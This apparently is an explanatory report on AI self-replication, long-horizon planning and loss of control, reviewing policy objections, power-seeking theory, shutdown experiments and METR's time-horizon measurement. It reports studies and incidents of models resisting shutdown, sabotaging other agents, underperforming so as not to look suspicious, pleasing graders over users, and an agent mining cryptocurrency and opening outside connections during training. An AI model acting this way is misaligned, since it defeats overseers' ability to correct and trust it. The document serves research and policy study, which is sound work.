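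A closer precedent is an operation the US Justice Department announced in January 2024. With a court's permission, the FBI deleted malicious software from hundreds of home and office routers that Chinese state-backed hackers had taken over. Many of the routers were too old to receive updates from their manufacturers, and restarting one undid the protections the FBI had added. Deleting a copy of a program without repairing the device leaves the device open to another copy.

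A prepared plan would settle who may order a removal, which companies must help and how quickly, and how the owners find out. Police, courts, internet providers, device makers and the sites that host open-weight models would all need to take part and rehearse. The legal questions are probably harder than the technical ones. An official who can delete a program from a million private devices without asking the owners has a great deal of power, and an error could disable all those devices. If legislators wait until copies are spreading, they will have little time to write good limits on that power.

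### Is one weak provider enough?

The most common objection to these defences is that coverage would be uneven. Fortune reported that American cloud providers were worried about restrictions that allied countries didn't match. If only some providers check their customers, honest customers are inconvenienced, while a copy of an AI model needs just one provider that doesn't check. Banking has had the same problem for decades, and governments responded by setting up the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls against money laundering so that banks elsewhere treat transactions with them more cautiously. Cloud providers and networks could do something similar. Money laundering continues, but it is slower and more expensive than it would be if every bank ignored it.

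One provider with weak safeguards might well be enough for a single copy to survive, but a large population needs a lot of hardware, and one provider's supply is limited. If every copy had to run there, the provider could also shut them all down, so replication would not have removed the central off switch. Someone would still have to persuade or compel the company to act, which could take a long time in a country with an uncooperative government. Hijacked household devices are a harder problem because they have millions of owners and no single company controls them all.

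The objection about privacy is harder to answer. Every identity check creates a store of personal documents that someone can steal or a government can misuse. A provider could have a trusted third party confirm that a customer is genuine without passing on the documents, but this only reduces the number of places that hold them. Better passwords and longer support for devices need no such records and protect people from ordinary criminals, so they are worth having even if no AI model ever tries to spread. Identity checks on small rentals are much harder to justify unless that threat is real.

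## The case that these capabilities are the wrong target

Some critics doubt that planning and replication pose a big enough threat to justify rules aimed at either ability. Two Princeton computer scientists think that access matters more than ability, so policy should limit what AI systems may do. Several security experts see a self-replicating model as an unusually large kind of malware. Some safety researchers do expect AI to threaten human control but think escaped copies would add little to the danger.

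### Limiting what systems are allowed to do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument about access in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that growing capability brings an AI system more power, which then leads to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people who fear superintelligence are too pessimistic about stopping capable systems from gaining power, and so rely too much on giving powerful systems the right goals. A model that could carry out a year-long plan has little power if it can only read one folder and draft emails for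 somebody else to send.

Most of the tools Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from older fields. Computer security has the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, and added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010. Designers can also make an agent's actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee the capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because usually that person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a competitor that skips the approval. Osogami's limit on consecutive actions would have the same problem if regulators set it low.

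Proponents of this view expect market forces to provide much of the pressure to control AI, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after a worse safety record and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of companies in an industry where regulators can take a licence away, and companies that sell software agents usually don't have a licence that regulators could revoke.

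Narayanan and Kapoor's second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but thinks that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies unusual government powers. They reply that any policy of keeping dangerous abilities scarce is brittle. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government determined to preserve the gap would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They ask anyone who proposes such a policy to say where the restrictions would end.

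Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was to pay people who reported flaws, improve browsers and operating systems, automate testing and repair software faster, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites, and that governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

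The scarcity argument is strong against restricting access to a model that already exists, but weaker against Cohen's proposal, which would stop anyone from training the system. Open-weight developers would then have no better planner to catch up with, although this would require an agreement covering every country able to build one.

The argument about permissions has a different weakness. A system good at hacking can take access that nobody gave it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before its release. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come much more from deploying AI than from developing it. An escaped copy also has no employer to restrict its permissions, so least privilege would have to protect the machines it tries to enter. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay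 is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that technical progress on alignment is urgent.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, it would badly damage their view, because a system that persuasive could talk the people who control its permissions into granting more. Their view would also suffer if a closely monitored system with minimal access repeatedly broke out. The Hugging Face breach isn't such a case, because nobody was monitoring the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it an example of the carelessness they want to end.

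### A worm with a planner attached

In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that language models could hack into a series of machines and set up working copies of themselves there. Live Science asked outside experts about the result. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described a sequence of "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who heads innovation at HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and directed them to deliberately vulnerable machines.

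On this view, copying the model is the least attractive part of the attack. The weights in the experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, a conspicuous amount to move around a monitored network. Watkins thought the most powerful models could not feasibly replicate, given the hardware they need. A criminal can more easily keep one copy of the model at home and use it to direct attacks on many machines. Watkins expects criminals to use agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out, and he ranks self-replication below ransomware, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers as a concern. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, similarly judged the threat in Anthropic's later warning about small models to be less novel than it seems.

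If these critics are right, a separate capability threshold for replication adds little. Most models that could spread through other people's machines would also meet a threshold for hacking, and companies could defend against them with the measures they already need against human intruders.

But familiar kinds of malware can still do enormous harm. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries by exploiting a single flaw. The usual remedy for a worm is to repair the flaw it exploits, but that may not work against a worm that uses AI. CleverHans, a research lab at the University of Toronto, has built an experimental worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine, so there is no one flaw to repair. When one copy fails to get into a machine, other copies reason afresh and try again. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes the researchers'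 conclusion that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop it. Clark suggests that people may need to release AI agents to hunt such worms. Those agents would presumably have to enter private machines, which raises the same legal questions as having the police delete software remotely.

The objection about size also depends on which model is spreading. On an office network that carries one gigabit per second, 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes to copy. An 18-gigabyte model with nine billion weights takes less than two and a half minutes. Anthropic's warning about household devices concerned small models, and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that copy only the small files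 that make up the scaffolding around a model, though such agents depend on whoever runs the model. A worm that runs on its victims' hardware leaves them to pay for the computing, so "costly" may be a better description of the damage than of the attacker's expenses.

The experts quoted by Live Science took the research seriously. Casanova-Mazet thought the pace was new, since the success rate of Anthropic's models had risen from 6% to 81% within 12 months. Watkins saw the study as a warning about where ordinary threats are heading.

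If an outbreak kept spreading for weeks after people had repaired the flaws it first used, that would show that the comparison with ordinary worms was no longer valid. Outsiders might not hear about it promptly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites two 2026 incidents as examples of the danger of under-reporting, one involving the software library RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal.

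### Escaped copies would be poor and outnumbered

Safety researchers argued over replication in May 2024, after Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, called it one of the main reasons to worry about AI. Segerie argued that if a chip costs $1 an hour to rent and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the agent can pay for another copy, which can do the same. The number of copies might level off, but removing them all would be extremely expensive, because a single survivor could start again. Over time, the copies best at avoiding deletion would remain. Segerie put the chance of a gradual loss of control at 60% if AI became able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, and wanted a treaty to prevent such systems from spreading.

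Richard Ngo replied under the post that this was not a compelling threat. Ngo takes the wider danger seriously but expects it to come from AI systems inside important institutions. While an escaped copy was hiding from the police and struggling to pay for hardware, companies would be giving millions of other models sensitive work, including improving AI. If those models had bad aims, they would already have the computers, money and trust that the escaped copy lacked.

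The copy would also fall behind. If it somehow obtained 1% of a leading company's hardware, a training run that took the company three months would take the copy 25 years with the same methods. Ngo compared worrying about escaped copies to worrying about North Korea's weapons program while the United States and China race to invent a terrible new weapon. North Korea could cause trouble, but its program would always be much smaller, and governments able to stop the main race could deal with it too.

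The forum essay *The Agentic Clusterfuck* adds the economic argument that a lone AI can't earn enough to keep running, because any firm can start a new AI worker for less. In an invented example, a firm that buys computing in bulk might run an agent for $2.00 an hour, and competition might push the price of the agent's work down to $2.20 an hour. An escaped copy that pays $3.00 an hour for the same computing would lose 80 cents an hour. The essay argues that crime probably wouldn't pay enough either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies can run their own agents more efficiently.

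Other researchers share Ngo's view of where the larger danger lies. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This finding doesn't show how they would rank escaped copies, but it fits the companies' decision to move their thresholds towards automated research.

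The best reply to Ngo in the discussion was that if people decided to slow AI down, companies would stop but escaped copies might not. One commenter guessed that having fairly powerful AIs at large could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world capable of pausing AI development could easily throttle the copies as well. That seems overconfident, because a government can find a few enormous data centres much more easily than thousands of small groups of chips. Another participant had rented three powerful AI servers the week before without any identity check. Ngo's point about hardware still helps, however, since copies with very little of it would catch up slowly with companies that had paused. They would catch up much faster if they could steal a better model instead of training one.

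Even the commenter who argued most carefully that copies of roughly human ability would be hard to eliminate did not expect them to control 5% of the world's AI chips, or to be able to take over with those skills alone. Both sides thought that some copies might survive, and they disagreed mostly about how much this would matter.

Ngo never applied the argument to superintelligent systems, and said that replication by those would be "pretty terrible". This makes the objection less reassuring as models improve. The objection would be shown to be wrong if investigators found escaped copies running on a substantial share of the world's AI hardware, or improving about as fast as the companies' own models. A slowdown that failed because copies kept advancing would be even stronger evidence against it, but by then it would be late to change policy.

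Ngo also pointed out that researchers introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark that is easier to measure than the dangers it tends to accompany. That is a reason to keep testing for it even if escaped copies are a minor threat. A model that can't do the fairly ordinary work of keeping itself running on its own probably can't do the harder things that worry Ngo more, at least without help from the institution that runs it.

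### The same skill makes agents useful

A practical objection to limiting long-horizon ability is that customers are paying for it. An agent that spends two weeks repairing the security flaws in a hospital's network must remember what it has tried, recover from its mistakes and find a way around missing software. An agent trying to spread through the same network needs those skills too. A cap on these skills would hold back the repairs, while a criminal with an open-weight model could ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that restrictions on a tool with many good uses fall on everyone who would benefit from it. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and much of that work takes a long time.

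This objection is strongest against a cap on the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Cohen's proposal instead limits the optimisation horizon, and only for systems above a certain level of capability, while MONA is meant to keep the skill but remove the distant objective. Both approaches have drawbacks. MONA, for example, gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI's work becomes harder to follow and control when it completes larger tasks from end to end without supervision. They call letting it do so "an ever-present temptation", but expect the resulting risks to discourage companies from going too far.

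Developers could measure how much benefit a limit on the optimisation horizon would sacrifice. If agents trained with one-step objectives completed two-week jobs about as well as ordinary agents, the limit would sacrifice little and this objection would be much weaker. DeepMind's experiments with language models used two-step tasks, which are far too short to settle the question.

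## Does planning further ahead make a model resist control?

Cohen's proposal would give up some useful agents for the sake of safety, which is worthwhile only if a long optimisation horizon makes a system harder to correct. Theorems about ideal agents support that claim fairly directly. Experiments with language models have found many cases of disobedience, including attempts to block a shutdown, but nearly all of these experiments vary the prompt or the amount of training, not the horizon.

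### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alex Turner and co-authors gave the best-known formal argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves through a world with a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for acting that earns as much discounted reward as possible. Turner and co-authors consider all the rewards that someone might have specified and prove that, in certain kinds of world, most of them make it optimal to keep options open and stay switched on.

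A small example shows why. Suppose an agent can accept a shutdown, which leaves it in one state for good, or walk through a corridor to *n* other states and stay in whichever pays best. We draw the reward of every state at random between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts by γ per step. The chance that accepting the shutdown is optimal is then

P(off) = 1 − (1 − γ)/2 − γ*n*/(*n* + 1)

If γ is 0, only the next step counts, so the agent compares the "off" state with the corridor and accepts shutdown half the time. As γ approaches 1, the corridor stops mattering and the agent compares "off" with the best of the other states. It then accepts shutdown a quarter of the time if there are three other states, and 1% of the time if there are 99. The agent resists because the best of 99 random rewards is very likely to beat a single one, not because it values survival. Still, a longer optimisation horizon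 does cause more resistance here, as the case for a ban requires.

Turner and co-authors define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible rewards. This definition does not guarantee that moving to a state with more power is more likely to be optimal, and they give a counterexample in which it is less likely. Their theorems therefore need further conditions on how the world is laid out.

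The implications for trained models are less clear. Developers choose rewards deliberately, and they could choose one that rewards stopping on request. A result about most rewards is weak evidence about how easily a developer could find one of the exceptions. The result also assumes optimal agents, and real models fall well short of optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption. It covers many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing some parameter, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. Power makes more outcomes reachable, so most settings of the parameter still favour seeking it.

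Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to machine learning by arguing that trained models should tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Turner's objection to Cohen's argument was that this condition may not hold. The theorems therefore imply that if training produces something close to a far-sighted optimiser, we should expect it to resist shutdown under most goals. Experiments are needed to find out whether training does produce one.

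### Shutdown tests and their reruns

The most widely discussed experiment comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025 it gave models a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, the models saw a message saying that the machine would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, and sometimes did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

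A Google DeepMind team built a close copy of this test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and described the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so a run counted as a failure if the model looked around the file system before asking.

| What the researchers told the model | Complied |
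|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The team concluded that the model was trying to reconcile conflicting instructions and that the test offers little evidence of a drive to survive. The clarified instructions also stopped the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

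Palisade's follow-up used different wording and reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried that wording and agreed that it worked less well. For *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week BlueDot project, a participant in a safety course reran Palisade's code on o4-mini. The model blocked the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. After the participant adapted DeepMind's instructions, the model blocked it in none of another 100 runs. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.3%. Even rates this low could matter for a model that handles millions of tasks.

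One reader commented on DeepMind's post that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. In the reader's view, the model had reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, as the theory predicts, and had then given more weight to a clear order. The reader expected this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as developers do more reinforcement learning on long tasks. DeepMind's side replied that the results show only that the model protected one assigned task, not that it has a general tendency towards self-preservation.

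The last row of the table shows that all three models shut down every time once they had handed in their answers. An agent with an objective that reached far beyond the quiz would have had a reason to keep running, so this is evidence against such an objective, at least in this setting. It is not conclusive, because Gemini often suspected a trick. It wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of its noncompliant runs without an advance warning and 89% of those with one.

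All five rows also use the same trained model, so the variation from 7% to 100% comes entirely from the situation and the prompt. The experiment can't show what effect a different training horizon would have had.

Prompt wording does not obviously explain every case. Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. But Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism after positive interactions with that model. Dawn Song, who worked on the study, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the goal's importance. The behaviour is also hard to see as far-sighted planning, since saving another model doesn't clearly help an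 agent with its own task.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of loss of control and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious limitations. None of the 19 studies is a reliable guide to behaviour in real use. The reviewers also note that their selection probably favours striking positive results and covers only models available up to mid-2025.

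### Reinforcement learning and the wish to please the grader

More informative work follows one model through training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, rewards. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, using the example of a program that steered a boat in circles to collect reward without having any concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might behave perfectly because it expects the grader to catch any cheating.

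Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that follows its developer's intentions will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader and the user or developer prefer. They generate about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing, and a similar number in which the user or developer prefers the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. Any difference in how the two copies behave then shows whose preferences the model follows.

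The opposing preference is essential because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers also checked the method on three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

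They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was less honest than the early one in the first case and more honest in the second, so its honesty depended more on what it had learned about the grader.

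When the documents set authorities other than the grader against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests the late version wasn't just better at absorbing documents. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

The trend in o3 varied from one coding test to another, and it may not be universal. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend and did not find it. The project used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One course project can't overturn the original study, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or on how its developer trained it.

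Other evidence suggests that models besides o3 have this tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs, although neither the prompts nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

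All this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model act to satisfy its grader against the wishes of the people it works for, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the optimisation horizon. The late version of o3 had received more training and was presumably more capable, but the study didn't compare shorter and longer horizons. A model that pursues a high score on its current task has a reason to deceive the grader but little reason to influence what happens after the task ends. For reward-seeking to produce lasting resistance, the model would have to pursue future scores as well, as the agent in Cohen's camera example does.

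Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how short-term aims might grow into longer ones. One copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task. It could then pass the goal to other copies through shared notes or memory, so the goal might need to arise only once. This is plausible but still a hypothesis.

### Varied training may matter more than long training

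In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Their account, called Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

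Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training. If there are ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets about 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets about ten. Working out what the grader will reward is useful in every task, so that strategy gets 10,000 chances in both cases. Training on more kinds of task therefore gives this strategy a greater advantage over the narrow tricks.

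An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to win, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor, so the boundary between winning and losing is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

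This work gives regulators a reason to look at the variety of tasks a model is trained on, as well as the horizon. If the prediction is right, a model trained on thousands of different tasks lasting a few minutes each could become more reward-seeking than one trained on a few kinds of very long task. Variety and horizon will often increase together, because companies want agents that can do many kinds of long job.

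### Two incidents with working agents

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes behaviour that nobody was testing for, which appeared during the training of an agent called ROME. The team was using Alibaba's cloud service, whose firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team suspected a break-in or a configuration mistake, but the times of the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was running code. ROME had probed the internal network, used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency, and opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the operators' control. Its tasks neither asked for these actions nor required them.

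The researchers call the actions "instrumental side effects", which suggests that the agent was gathering resources for some further purpose. The logs show that the agent took the actions, but not why. Mining cryptocurrency would not obviously have raised its score on a programming task, and an agent that learns by trial and error will try some things that serve no plan. We can't tell whether planning ahead contributed without comparing the agent to a version trained on a shorter horizon. Like the Hugging Face breach, the incident happened before anyone had released the model.

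In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers deliberately created a conflict between agents. They gave three copies of a model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others. Over four hours, copies of every model tested came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly stopped one another's programs and disguised their own.

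Anthropic ran 120 such episodes per model. Most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes across models, the agents also cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to step in. But the stronger models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic warns that more capable models do not reliably cooperate better.

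The agents fought one another, not their users, so this is only indirect evidence about human control. Conflicting instructions caused the fight, and how it ended depended partly on the model, even though every model had the same four hours. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had assigned. That is a sensible way to end a dispute, but the agents made a binding decision without asking their users.

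### Evidence that capable models stay correctable

The truces among copies of Mythos 5 don't fit the idea that skill at long tasks leads directly to resistance, because newer models would then be getting steadily harder to correct. Progress is uneven, though, since GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Reinforcement learning can also make models less likely to resist control. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations that called for good traits, such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (accepting correction). The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them with hostile prompts. So what developers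 reward seems to matter a great deal, however far ahead a model plans.

Learning to cheat in training sometimes leads models to worse behavior, but not always. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. But the forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone without becoming severely misaligned.

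These encouraging results share a weakness, because a model trying to please its grader would also do well on tests of good behaviour. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such evaluations. Failures have also continued. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) documents leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, a year after a report in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown.

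### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies lengthens a language model's optimisation horizon while holding everything else fixed and measures whether the model resists correction. The closest is DeepMind's Camera Dropbox experiment with MONA. The horizon clearly mattered there, but the experiment used a tiny grid world and nobody was trying to shut the agent down.

Comparing successive commercial models can't show whether planning further ahead makes a model resist control. Training usually counts rewards up to the end of a task, so when a company moves from ten-minute tasks to two-week ones, it lengthens the model's planning horizon and improves its skill at the same time.

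A better experiment would train several copies of one model on the same varied set of long tasks with the same computing power. The copies would differ only in how many steps of later reward counted, perhaps 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Short-horizon copies might learn more slowly, so the researchers would compare versions with equal success rates. They would then try to interrupt each copy, sometimes when it still had a lot of reward to gain and sometimes when it had none, with and without a clear instruction that stopping takes priority. The results should differ depending on which of the three main explanations is right.

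| Source of the resistance | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Optimisation horizon | Among equally skilled copies, those with longer horizons resist more, especially when stopping costs them later reward |
| General capability | Equally skilled copies resist equally, and more skilled ones resist more |
| Prompt | A clear instruction removes the resistance from every copy |

More than one of these could be true. To reduce the risk that the models merely recognise a test, researchers could use a method that Højmark and colleagues suggest for other traits that are hard to test openly. Half the copies would learn from documents that a shutdown ends only the present task, and the other half would learn that it also ends their chance of any later reward. If this difference changed the behaviour of only the long-horizon copies, that would be strong evidence for the claim behind a ban.

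A negative result would be less decisive, because Cohen expects an agent to behave well while it has little chance of preventing its own shutdown. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment as models improved. They would also need a reliable way to tell when two copies are equally good at long tasks.

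## Can long-horizon ability be measured well enough to set a limit?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI model can complete, so it is the natural starting point for limiting that ability. It works fairly well for tracking how fast models improve, but its estimates for the best models are too uncertain for a regulator to decide whether a particular model is above or below a legal limit.

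### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's 2026 task set contains about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. They fall into about 80 families of similar tasks and take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. METR times professionals with about five years of experience on average, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher usually estimates the length.

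The model then attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) fits the success curve to these results by choosing the 50% time horizon *h* and the slope β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The slope sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

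Rearranging the curve gives *t*, the task length at which the model should succeed with any chosen probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, which leaves *h*. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 90% it is 1/9.

### One model, four horizons

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to recover the slope:

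1/β = ln(14.5 / 1.05) / ln 4 ≈ 1.89, so β ≈ 0.53

The formula then gives the task length for any other success rate.

| Chance of success | Task length for a person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 14 minutes | calculated from the curve |
| 99% | about 9 seconds | calculated from the curve |

Suppose a law prohibited models with time horizons above eight hours. Opus 4.6 would be well over the limit at a 50% success rate and far below it at 80%, so the law would have to specify a success rate. The right rate depends on the danger. An agent needs a high success rate if it gets only one chance before its operators notice, but a low one may be enough if it can fail a hundred times undetected. The same curve gives Opus 4.6 a 10% chance of success on tasks of about 930 hours, or more than five months of full-time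 work, though METR has no tasks nearly that long.

Repeated attempts may also help less than the curve suggests. When GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at how the model did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, where retrying would help little, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 99% figure in the table isn't credible, and METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, which already distorts the curve. In one check, METR altered Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled. A developer could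 therefore bring a model under a limit on the 50% time horizon by making it better at easy tasks.

### Revisions and error bars

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

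The larger task set narrowed the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published, which a developer could in principle train on, lowered the estimate by another 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that second drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine, but the estimate still depended heavily on those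 few tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for the corrected estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March this already looked much too low, even though Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Tasks were already scarce at shorter lengths. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models' time horizons rose from one hour to four during 2025, a range in which the original set had only 14 tasks.

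The human times are also rough. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated length most for the longest tasks in the set, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

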